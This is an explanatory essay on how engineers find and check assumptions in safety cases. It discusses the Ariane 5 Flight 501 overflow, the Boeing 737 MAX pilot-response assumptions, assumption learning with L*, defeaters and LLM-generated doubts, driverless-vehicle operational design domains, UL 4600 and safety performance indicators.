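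The reason for letting the alignment function run on dated from more than ten years earlier. If an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in its last few seconds, a normal alignment would take at least 45 minutes, and the team could miss a short launch window. Letting the function run on for 50 seconds gave the ground equipment time to take back control, so the countdown could restart quickly. The Ariane team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that they considered it unwise to change a program that worked well.

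The alignment function calculates a number called BH, for horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, BH became too large for the integer and the conversion failed.

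The same software had been safe on Ariane 4 by a wide margin. As a rough illustration, if BH rises in proportion to horizontal velocity and each rocket gains that velocity steadily, Ariane 4 would have needed about 150 seconds to reach the value that Ariane 5 reached in 30. The alignment function would have stopped long before then.

The programmers knew that conversions of this kind could fail. They had examined every operation that might cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three, including BH, unprotected because the unit's computer was meant to use no more than 80% of its capacity and because they reasoned that these variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The French article *bogues de logiciel et bogues de management 737 max et autres catastrophes* reproduces the code that protected BH's vertical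 counterpart, which stores 32,767 if the value is above that number. Limiting BH in the same way would have produced a wrong value, but probably a harmless one, since the alignment results had no use after lift-off.

Firms at several contractual levels had agreed to leave BH unprotected. Lions reports that the code did not mention their reasons, and that there was no evidence that anyone had checked those reasons against trajectory data. When the firms made the decision, they did not fully understand which values BH might reach after lift-off. Their conclusion was correct for Ariane 4, but they had little evidence for it even there.

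### Two healthy units shut themselves down

The failed conversion ended the flight because of a rule in the unit's specification. After any exception (an error that interrupts a running program), the unit had to report the failure, save a record of it and shut down its processor. It could not restart in flight because recalculating the attitude from scratch is too difficult.

Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense for random hardware faults, because the other unit can take over. If each unit has a one in a thousand chance of such a fault during a flight, and the faults are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But two units that run the same program on nearly the same data will fail together if the program is at fault, so a second unit gives no protection against software faults. The board found that people on the Ariane programme regarded software as correct until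 someone showed it to be faulty, and recommended the opposite view. It also suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimate of the rocket's attitude.

Le Lann identifies two unstated assumptions made by the designers: that at most one inertial unit would fail during a flight, and that a failed unit would fall silent. On Flight 501, the failed unit sent diagnostic data instead. Correcting the second assumption would not have saved the flight, because neither unit was still navigating by then, but leaving it uncorrected could have caused the loss of a later flight.

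### Why reviews and tests missed the fault

The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the inertial unit's requirements. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but never with the new rocket's countdown and flight path. Engineers could have run such a test on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable to imitate the launcher's rotation and feeding in artificial signals in place of the accelerometers' output. The board judged that this would have exposed the fault.

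The main contractor had another opportunity to catch the error when it ran a large number of simulated flights, in which the simulated launcher responded to the commands of the real main computer. These flights covered the planned trajectory, but software models stood in for the two inertial units. The project had originally planned to include the real units and feed them simulated sensor signals. It dropped this idea in 1992, partly because the artificial signals would not be precise enough, and partly because the supplier's own tests were supposed to have qualified the units fully. Those tests did not include the planned trajectory. Lions calls the project's reasons technically valid but argues that it would have been better to accept less precision and test the whole system.

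Reviewers did not make up for this. Reviews on a project of this size cover thousands of potential failures, and the justification for leaving BH unprotected was hard to find among the documents. The unit's specification also lacked what the board called a "declaration of limitation", a list of restrictions arising from how the supplier built the equipment. The board wanted such declarations to be mandatory and thought that one would have revealed the conflict with the trajectory. It also recommended that reviewers consider the substance of an argument, not just check that somebody had carried out a verification.

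### The missing contract

Write b(t) for the value of BH at time t, as the software tries to store it. A contract for the inertial unit could then read:

- **Assumption:** −32,768 ≤ b(t) ≤ 32,767 at every moment t while the alignment function is running.
- **Guarantee:** The unit supplies correct attitude and velocity data until the end of the flight.

Ariane 4 flights met this assumption. Flight 501 did not, and a contract permits any behaviour once its assumption fails, including a shutdown.

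This version would be of little use to trajectory planners, because BH is a variable inside the supplier's software. The supplier would have had to translate the limit on BH into a limit on the launcher, such as "horizontal velocity stays below a stated value for the first 40 seconds after lift-off". Anyone with the planned trajectory could then have checked it against that limit.

The main computer also needs a contract, which assumes that at least one inertial unit is always working and that whatever the computer reads as flight data is flight data. The unit's guarantee discharges this assumption only while horizontal velocity stays within the limit. If the engineers had composed the two contracts, the limit would have become a residual assumption of the whole flight control system, and the main contractor, who knew the trajectory, would have been responsible for supporting it.

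They could also have removed the problem by weakening the assumption. If the alignment function stops at lift-off, b(t) has to stay within range only while the launcher is on the pad. The new contract has the same written guarantee and assumes less about the environment, so it refines the old one. The board's first recommendation was to switch the function off at lift-off. Le Lann notes in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that the function was off after lift-off on the next two Ariane 5 flights. The failure did not recur on either.

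### The dispute over Design by Contract

Bertrand Meyer saw the accident as a case for Design by Contract and for his language Eiffel. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, reject bad management, the programming language and poor testing as explanations. They argue that the engineers had recognised the risk and made a reasonable compromise for Ariane 4, but that others then reused the software without a precise specification of the conditions it required. The limit on BH appeared only in "an obscure part of a document" and nowhere in the code.

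Jézéquel and Meyer would have put a precondition at the top of the conversion routine, requiring the horizontal bias not to exceed a stated maximum. They think this would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because any competent quality assurance team would have checked that every use of the routine met its precondition. Automatic checks during testing might also have caught the error. They doubt that the checks could have stayed on in flight, given the limits on the computer's workload.

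The inquiry board described only "further reasoning" behind the decision to leave some variables unchecked, and found no sign that it drew on trajectory data. For the variable BH, the reasoning turned out to be faulty. Jézéquel and Meyer's account is therefore too generous to the engineers where it says that if you have proved that something cannot happen, you are entitled not to check for it.

Ken Garlington, who developed flight control software at Lockheed Martin, disagreed in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), which begins with errors in the precondition itself. The precondition checks a number that is already an integer, but the failure happened during the conversion from floating point, before this check would have run. It also has no lower limit, so a bias of −40,000 would pass. The right maximum also depends on how the software scales the number. If it maps a range of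 −25 to 25 onto all the available integers, the limit is 25, not 32,767. These mistakes are easy to correct in a two-page article and do not refute the method, but they show that its inventor could get this contract wrong even when he knew what had happened.

Garlington's larger objection, set out in a first draft of *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"* (Garlington, 1997), is that much still has to happen after someone writes the precondition. The reviewers need the right expertise. They have to read the code as well as the documents about it, pick out this condition from many others, and have the data to see that Ariane 5 violates it. The supplier's reviewers did not have the data, because the trajectory was missing from their requirements. A reviewer from the main contractor might have had it, but the main contractor had helped decide to leave the trajectory out and might have seen no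 reason to question that decision. Garlington thought a full system test would have found the fault without any contract, which agrees with the board's findings.

Jézéquel answered on a web page that also collects comments from Dewar and other programmers. He denied that the article had claimed so much, and said that Design by Contract was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. He thought it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it somewhere new. This position is much easier to defend than "probably yes", and Garlington's objections hardly apply to it. Dewar, an advocate of the language Ada, added that almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the crash, so the accident could not show that one language was better than another.

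Le Lann also disagreed with the inquiry board, which had blamed errors in the specification and design of the software. BH depends on how fast the launcher moves, which programmers don't control, so the engineers who design the launcher have to supply its range. If the supplier had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16-bit limit, Flight 501 would have failed in the same way, and nobody would have called it a software error. In the later essay, Le Lann adds that only an engineer who knew the Ariane 5 design could have known that the alignment function was useless after lift-off.

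Le Lann's remedy is for system engineers to list every variable that depends on the outside world, state its range, and prove the overall design correct before anyone starts building the parts. His research group had developed a method for this, so he had a stake in his diagnosis, as Meyer did in his own. The two diagnoses are compatible, since Meyer wanted the limit on BH written down where people would see it and Le Lann wanted the people who knew the physics to supply the number.

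### Who would have had to read the contract?

Whether a contract would have saved the flight depends on who read it, when, and with what data.

| Moment | Possible reader | Could they have found the conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers leave BH unprotected | Supplier and its partners | Not from Ariane 4 data, because Ariane 4 meets the assumption |
| Partners omit the new trajectory from the unit's requirements | Main contractor's system engineers | Yes, by comparing the limit with the trajectory |
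| Supplier tests the unit | Supplier's testers | Only if someone gives them the trajectory |
| Project replaces the real units with models in its simulations | Main contractor's simulation engineers | Yes, if the models include the limit |
| Flight 501 | The unit's own software | Too late |

The last row follows from the shutdown rule. In Eiffel, a violated precondition raises an exception, and the specification required the processor to stop after any exception. If the checks had been left on, both units would have detected the broken contract and shut down, as they did in the actual flight.

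The best opportunity to catch the problem came when the partners decided which data the unit's requirements should contain. The main contractor's engineers knew the trajectory and had the authority to order a change. But they regarded the unit as proven equipment and would probably not have seen a precondition in its source code. Even if they had, they would have needed to trace how another firm's program calculated BH. They would have been much more likely to catch the problem if the first page of the specification had stated a maximum horizontal velocity, especially if a named person had to confirm that Ariane 5 stayed below it. The case therefore supports the board's declaration of limitation more than the precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer proposed.

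### Would a formal proof have helped?

The engineers had an informal argument that BH would stay in range, and they relied on its conclusion for Ariane 5, where one of the argument's premises was false. Nobody had formally proved the inertial unit's software correct, so Flight 501 is not an example of a valid proof that failed because of a false assumption.

Le Lann claims that the flight would have failed in the same way even if every module had been proved correct against the specifications of the time. This is right for a proof that the unit meets its specification, because the specification required it to shut down after an exception. It is less clear for a proof that no exception can occur. An engineer who attempted one would have been unable to complete it at the conversion of BH, since nothing in the program keeps the value below 32,768. The engineer would then have had to protect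 the variable, which would have saved the flight, or add the limit to the proof as an explicit assumption, which someone would still have had to compare with the Ariane 5 trajectory.

The programmers had identified BH as one of seven variables at risk and discussed it with their partners. They knew about the limit and the main contractor knew the trajectory, but no step in the project required anyone to check one against the other. We can therefore learn little from the accident about assumptions that never occur to anyone.

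## How are missing and mistaken assumptions found?

Somebody working on Flight 501 knew about the limit that mattered, but on other projects, either nobody has thought of the condition that will fail, or everybody has read it without doubting it.

An assumption can be missing, false or too vague to check. The delivery vehicle's contract, for example, does not mention that the controller's computer needs electricity. The assumption that obstacles never approach is written down but false. If the contract said only that the vehicle operates "in good visibility", two people in the same light fog could disagree about whether the condition held, and no measurement would settle it. Tests can expose a false assumption, but only after someone has written it down precisely.

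### What proof tools can report

The simplest check looks for assumptions that contradict each other, because any proof that relies on them is worthless. Many tools can also identify the small group of conflicting assumptions, so an engineer doesn't have to compare every pair in a list of 50.

Some tools list the assumptions that a proof used. Engineers do not have to find evidence for the others, but an assumption can also go unused because the model already has it built in. Suppose the vehicle's engineers model each obstacle as a fixed point on the road. The proof then succeeds without the assumption that obstacles do not approach, and the tool reports that assumption as unused. An engineer who deletes it from the safety case removes the only written record that obstacles have to stay still, although the proof still depends on this condition.

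A tool can also work out an assumption for itself. The weakest assumption is the one that rules out only those environments in which the component would break its guarantee. For the vehicle travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, with a report at d metres and a deceleration of a, it is

d > 5 + 50/a

The original contract required a report at 20 m and braking at 4 m/s² as separate conditions. The formula also allows brakes that deliver only 3.4 m/s² with a report at 20 m, because the vehicle then needs 19.7 m to stop. It allows 2.5 m/s² if the report comes at 26 m. Engineers who cannot find evidence for 4 m/s² in the rain could therefore look for better sensors instead.

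### Learning an assumption step by step

Few components have a weakest assumption that fits on one line. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, showed how a program can find a suitable assumption by trial and error. Their method applies to a system of two components, M₁ and M₂, that should together have a property P. It looks for an assumption A that passes two checks:

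1. M₁ has property P in every environment that satisfies A.
2. M₂ satisfies A.

If both succeed, the whole system has property P.

The example is a channel that passes on data. A component called Input accepts an item (the action "input"), hands it over ("send") and waits for an acknowledgement ("ack"). A component called Output receives the item, delivers it ("output") and then acknowledges it. The property is that inputs and outputs alternate, beginning with an input. Input is M₁, and the assumption about Output may refer only to send, output and ack.

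A learning algorithm, L*, builds the assumption as a small state machine. It first uses a model checker, a program that explores every state of a model, to test whether particular sequences of actions are safe for Input. For instance, an output at the start is unsafe because it would come before any input. Once L* has enough results, it constructs a candidate assumption, and the model checker applies the two checks.

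The first proposal allows sends and acknowledgements in any order but no outputs. It fails the first check, because the model checker finds the run "input, send, ack, input", in which two inputs occur with no output between them. L* learns from this run that an acknowledgement straight after a send is unsafe. Its second proposal requires an output between a send and its acknowledgement. Under this assumption Input has the required property, and Output satisfies the assumption, so the proof is complete. L* has produced a rule that nobody had to write down beforehand and that an engineer would recognise as sensible: do not acknowledge an item before delivering it.

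An assumption can also be too strong. Cobleigh et al. replaced Output with a version that can accept several sends before it delivers anything. The second proposal forbids an output after two sends in a row, so the new component fails the second check. The model checker then tests whether this sequence could make Input violate the property. It cannot, because Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement, so L* relaxes the assumption. Two proposals later it reaches the weakest assumption, which passes both checks. The procedure always ends with either a proof or a real violation. If the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals.

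Cobleigh and colleagues also tried the method on part of the control software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA. In the fourth round it found that the property was false. The largest step explored 464 states, against 3,630 for a direct check of the two components together, but the method took 8.6 seconds instead of 0.5. It therefore saved memory at the cost of time. Pasareanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) later let the assumption start with only a few of the actions that two components share and add others when the proof needed them. In several case studies, their learning methods scaled significantly better than checking the whole system. (Researchers have since generated assumptions for vision networks too.)

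### Phenomena outside the model

A weakest assumption accounts for some unexpected conditions even though it doesn't list them. Oil on the road, worn pads and a steep hill all reduce a, so the formula d > 5 + 50/a excludes them whenever they reduce it enough to matter. But the 5 comes from a reaction time of 0.5 s, which is correct only while the controller's computer is running.

Suppose the battery is old, and its voltage dips when the sensor heater switches on. The computer restarts just as a report arrives, and the restart takes one second. The vehicle travels 15 m before it starts to brake and hits the obstacle at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). Every written assumption is still true, since the report arrives at 20 m, the brakes deliver 4 m/s² and the obstacle stands still.

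Voltage is not a variable in the engineers' model, so no tool that works on the model can produce a statement about it. If the engineers added voltage and how the computer depends on it, a tool could calculate the lowest safe value, but somebody would have to think of voltage first.

### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis can help engineers find a missing assumption because it starts from the machine and the harm it could do, rather than from the proof. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask what would happen if each part failed. They would therefore consider the battery even though the contract does not mention it. A fault tree works in the other direction, tracing "the vehicle hits an obstacle" back to "the command comes late" and then to "the computer is not running".

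Analysts have to apply both methods to the complete vehicle, because software can cause harm only through the system around it. The fuel-level program that Graydon and Bate discuss, for example, has no mass or energy of its own. Hazard analysis is also limited by the analysts' knowledge of the system, and it relies on assumptions that can themselves be false.

### The assumed pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX

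In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had assessed a software function called MCAS. The report is unusually useful here because Boeing had written down the assumptions that failed.

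MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. A high reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. On both accident flights the left sensor read far too high and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times in six minutes on the flight in Indonesia.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. It classified this hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it expected the pilots to deal with it. Four of the assumptions behind its assessment were:

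- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to reduce the force on the controls.
- They would follow the procedures they had memorised in training.

The assumptions were consistent with the US aviation regulator's rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing had also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but its testers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. In a real aircraft, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to pick out the stabiliser problem from several that began at about the same time, while the pilots in the simulator had only that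 one to recognise.

The NTSB found that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions on either accident flight or on an earlier flight of the Indonesian aircraft with the same fault. The earlier crew landed safely after the captain switched off the stabiliser's electric control, switched it on again, saw the problem return, then switched it off again and left it off.

The sensor fault made the aircraft depend on a quick response from its pilots and also made a quick response less likely, so a test of the assumption had to include the fault. The words "readily" and "immediately" also set no time limit that a test could check. There was also no standard way to check such claims. A joint study by the regulator and industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers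 consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the regulator develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots.

### How reliably do reviewers find flaws?

A reviewer might have asked why the simulator tests left out the sensor fault. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) gives some idea of how often reviewers notice such gaps. The researchers collected eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers, working separately, then read all three and marked any faulty reasoning.

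| Safety argument | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 14 |

(The reviewers later agreed that one of the three points about the waste store was sound.)

The reviewers' findings overlapped little. In the first argument, they had only four findings in common, all cases where a claim rested on irrelevant reasons. They shared none of the 13 fallacies of other kinds that they reported. Each reviewer marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but they chose different passages. Vague assumptions may therefore be hard to find by review, because a reader who settles on one meaning may not notice another.

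The sample is small, two of the three arguments were preliminary, and the reviewers judged the reasoning without asking whether the systems were safe. The study therefore does not establish how common dangerous flaws are, but it does show that a second reader can find many things the first one missed.

Greenwell and his co-authors drew up a list of 33 fallacies from this work and from textbooks. One of them, oversimplification, matters for any safety case containing a proof. An author commits it by citing results from a model without showing that the model corresponds to the real system.

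### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to notice evidence in its favour. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed a method called Assurance 2.0 partly to counteract this. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that a traditional case relies on human judgement to check its evidence, assumptions and reasoning, and that this judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. In Assurance 2.0, people actively look for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument.

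The goal is indefeasibility, which in Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* means being unable to imagine any new information that would change one's mind. The idea comes from a philosophical puzzle about people who have reasons for a belief but are right only by luck. The delivery vehicle is also safe only by luck on the damp road where its brakes deliver 3.6 m/s². It stops in time, but the safety case's reason for expecting this is false.

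A defeater for the vehicle might read: "The controller commands full braking within 0.5 s, unless its computer is restarting when the report arrives." The engineers could refute it by testing the weakest permitted battery with every device switched on. If the voltage dips too far, the defeater stands and they must change the vehicle, perhaps by giving the computer its own battery. They could also accept the problem as a residual doubt and explain why it is tolerable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) states that a case is incomplete, and its top claim unsupported, until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

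"Every potential defeater" can only mean every defeater that somebody has raised, so the result depends on the search for them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) mentions counterclaims and counter-cases as ways to structure that search. An engineer states the opposite of a claim, such as "the vehicle will hit somebody", and makes the strongest possible argument for it.

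Checklists can help too. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts the defeaters from six safety arguments into seven categories. One category, contextual defeaters, covers assumptions that stop holding in operation, for example because of faults, human error, wrong settings, failed monitoring or the weather. One of the paper's examples is that a drone's battery will last for the mission unless the wind is stronger than expected. A team that worked through this category for the delivery vehicle would have a good chance of considering the battery. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that a list drawn from published cases may reinforce known patterns and overlook new kinds of problem.

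A search for defeaters can also be done for show. Some practitioners express confidence as the share of identified doubts they have eliminated, such as nine out of ten. An author can raise that score by adding doubts that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls such doubts "confidence-inflating" and proposes a record for each defeater that gives the reason for raising or dismissing it, its possible impact and the assumptions behind that judgement. Reviewers could then reopen a dismissed doubt when one of those assumptions changes.

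### Language models as a source of doubts

Language models can produce defeaters by the hundred, so the harder task is now judging them. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed 171 defeaters that researchers had generated for a 2024 study. These concerned two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One objection was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system and assumed that its warnings would always come in time, which is the sort of unwritten assumption a reviewer hopes to find.

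Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Rohlinger and his co-authors measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. The lowest value came from the "why" scores for the cruise control, where the experts agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters. That value overstates their disagreement, because both experts gave most of these defeaters the top score, which makes agreement by chance likely. They still disagreed on which reasons were weak.

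The same team trained a program to do the scoring. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean that it labelled everything correctly. But it learned from defeaters that the experts agreed on, which are probably the easier ones. It also works by comparing texts, so it can recognise a defeater that is specific and well placed in the argument but can't find out whether the collider's monitoring system is really slow.

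Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, describes a small experiment on Hardens, a project that developed a demonstration protection system for nuclear reactors and built its case largely on formal proofs. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini to extract the project's claims and find defeaters for them. One defeater Gemini found was that a formal model left out timing, the environment and hardware failures. A language model can therefore point to phenomena that a proof tool working within the formal model cannot express.

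The two lists came to about 40 defeaters. To estimate how many both models had missed, Bloomfield used a method that biologists use to count fish. As an illustration, if one list has 25 entries, the other has 28, and they share 10, the estimated total is 25 × 28 / 10 = 70, of which the two lists together contain 43. Bloomfield's own estimate was also about 70, though he called it speculative. The formula requires independent lists, but models with similar training data will tend to find the same defeaters, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

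Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although they found the general class it belongs to. He thought the exercise helped his understanding, but warned that long, persuasive lists can obscure the key issues and replace thinking.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works and concluded that none had demonstrated that the idea works. In one test, a model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had written for part of the collider's argument. But such examples were published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had read. Graydon and Lehman also point out that ordinary hazard analysis should find some of the published defeaters, such as a power failure. They want to know whether a model does better than alternatives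 such as giving engineers a checklist, a comparison that neither Bloomfield nor Rohlinger and colleagues made. Models have improved a great deal since these defeaters were generated, so current ones probably miss fewer, but somebody still has to decide which of several hundred doubts to investigate.

### What the contract form exposes

Contracts are most useful for finding assumptions that are missing at the boundary between components. Greenwell and his co-authors criticised the European airspace argument because it considered each region separately and ignored aircraft that cross between regions. A contract for each region would have to state what the region assumes about arriving aircraft. If no neighbouring region guaranteed this, the assumption would remain visible in the composed contract. The method works only if the contracts have a variable for arriving aircraft, just as the delivery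 vehicle's contract would need one for voltage.

Writing a formal contract also removes some vagueness. An engineer cannot enter "good visibility" into a proof tool and has to write a condition such as V ≥ 50, but someone still has to specify how and where to measure V.

A false assumption looks the same as a true one in a contract. If Boeing had written a contract for MCAS, "the crew responds immediately" would have passed into the contract for the whole aircraft with no sign that it was false. A more exact version might have been that the crew switches off the stabiliser's electric control within ten seconds, while the control column is shaking and the airspeed and altitude alerts are active. Testers could have checked this with pilots in a simulator. But only someone who had traced the effects of a faulty sensor through the cockpit would have known to include the alerts.

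## How are assumptions about operating conditions checked in use?

If every reviewer misses a false assumption, the right measurements on the road may still reveal it. Companies that run driverless vehicles declare in advance which conditions they designed for. They can then collect data that might contradict the safety case and equip each vehicle to detect conditions it cannot handle.

### The operational design domain

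A company's declared operational design domain (ODD) usually covers road types, geographic area, weather, speed and time of day. For the delivery vehicle, it might be "streets on the town's delivery list, while dry, at up to 10 m/s, with visibility of at least 50 m". In a contract, nearly all of these conditions belong among the assumptions. The speed limit is an exception because the controller enforces it.

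California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves the ODD of each company that runs driverless taxis in the state. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records a November 2025 approval that let the company expand into San Diego and Sacramento. An approved ODD can be very wide. In *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) objected to Waymo's request to carry paying passengers throughout the city, at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars. An ODD this wide excludes very little, so the cars have to cope with almost anything that happens in San Francisco.

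A company can choose the streets and hours in which its vehicles operate but not the weather, so a vehicle can leave its operational design domain (ODD) without moving. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on driverless vehicle safety, lists this among the problems specific to autonomous systems. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), he asks who or what handles a departure from the specified environment. The driver does this in an ordinary van, but the safety case for a driverless van needs a claim about what happens next. That claim is easy to forget if the safety case's author has recorded the ODD only as a context element.

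### The conduct of other road users

An operating condition such as "dry city streets in daylight" does not specify how suddenly a pedestrian might step off the kerb. The engineering association IEEE (2022) covers such assumptions in its standard IEEE 2846-2022, since amended, which sets out a minimum list of assumptions, with bounds, about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) uses the example of a car passing a pedestrian to explain why the assumptions are limited to reasonable behaviour. The pedestrian could jump sideways into the road at any moment, but human drivers do not expect it, and a car that always allowed for it could hardly pass anybody.

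The delivery vehicle's revised contract, with its top speed of 8.7 m/s, makes one such assumption, that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s. A runner at 4 m/s violates it. The vehicle needs 15.6 m and 2.9 s to stop, and the runner covers 11.5 m in that time. The vehicle therefore has to start stopping when the runner is at least 27 m away, but the report may come at only 20 m.

Data can help set the bounds. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived numerical values for four scenarios from traffic data and tied them to a measurable rate of occurrence. That rate shows how often a bound will fail. If one pedestrian in 10,000 exceeds the bound, a fleet that meets 10,000 pedestrians a day should meet about one such pedestrian a day.

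IEEE 2846 covers only how road users move. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that the standard also doesn't specify how a vehicle's ODD should affect the assumptions, although people surely behave differently outside a school than on a motorway. According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), the standard has no procedure for checking conformity and does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe together. For example, two of the delivery vehicles could meet head-on in a narrow lane. Each assumes that nothing approaches faster than 1.5 m/s, but each is travelling at 8.7 m/s, which breaks the other's assumption. They need 31 m between them to stop.

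### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a safety standard for products, mainly vehicles, that operate without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case and gives criteria for judging it, but does not prescribe any technology. The case must cover the vehicle and any infrastructure, services and support processes on which safety relies. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) calls all of this the "item".

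The third edition of UL 4600, published in March 2023, added driverless trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). It was still the most recent edition on sale in June 2026. In 2021 Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, expected a new version every year or two, so the third edition has lasted longer than he expected.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, describe the standard's structure. Chapters 5 to 17 set out what the safety case must contain, in numbered clauses. "Prompt elements" under the clauses list points for the developer to consider. The standard grades these as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and has a further class for pitfalls.

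The lists run to hundreds of pages, but developers may leave out whatever they judge does not apply to their vehicle, and that judgement can be wrong. UL calls the lists non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them. It describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. A team that has answered every prompt has considered much more than most teams would think of alone, but it has still left out anything peculiar to its own vehicle and town that the standard's writers did not think of.

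The standard also requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) describes the assessor's job as mainly auditing the safety case for completeness and traceability. Experts within the development team do the technical assessment. The developer does not have to publish the safety case, so outsiders may learn that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 without learning what its developer assumed.

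### Safety performance indicators

Because the lists cannot be complete, UL 4600 also requires developers to look for evidence against the safety case for as long as the product is in use. They do this with safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric, measured rather than calculated, with a threshold and a link to a claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

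Most of the numbers a company collects are not safety performance indicators. How smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers, but it is an ordinary performance indicator unless a safety claim depends on it. The finding that a camera misses 1% of pedestrians is a metric without a threshold. Whether 1% is good enough depends on what the other sensors catch, so the threshold has to come from the safety case.

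A crossed threshold shows that the claim is false, but a claim can be false for years without its indicator crossing the threshold. The wording of the claim also matters. Koopman and Kane note that if a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km, a single incident does not refute the claim, since it may be the one allowed. The company has to look at the whole fleet's history to find out whether there have been too many incidents.

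Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators warn of harm before it happens, for example by counting how often one sensor misses a pedestrian another sensor detects. UL 4600 does not accept a set that contains only lagging indicators.

Nobody can attach an indicator to every claim in a large safety case, so Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators about the indicators. One is triggered when a system-level loss occurs but no indicator lower in the argument has been triggered. The delivery vehicle whose computer restarted when its battery voltage dipped would trigger it, because the vehicle would collide even though nothing was wrong with the brakes, the sensors or the obstacle. The engineers would learn from this indicator that an assumption was missing from their list, but only after the collision, and they would not learn which assumption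 it was.

### An indicator for the brakes

The claim to be checked is that, on every street on the list, the vehicle slows by at least 4 m/s² from 0.2 s after the command for full braking until it stops. The metric is the number of full-braking stops in which the measured deceleration falls below 4 m/s². Gentler stops are excluded because a vehicle pulling up at a customer's door may slow by only 1.5 m/s² without violating the claim.

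Since the claim is about every street and every stop, the threshold is zero, and one confirmed stop below 4 m/s² refutes it. A higher threshold, say one stop in 1,000, would need a weaker claim. The proof would cover 999 of every 1,000 stops, and the safety case would need a separate argument about the remaining one. If the instrument can be wrong by 0.1 m/s², a reading of 3.95 could come from a stop above 4 m/s², so the engineers should probably inspect the vehicle before they rewrite the argument.

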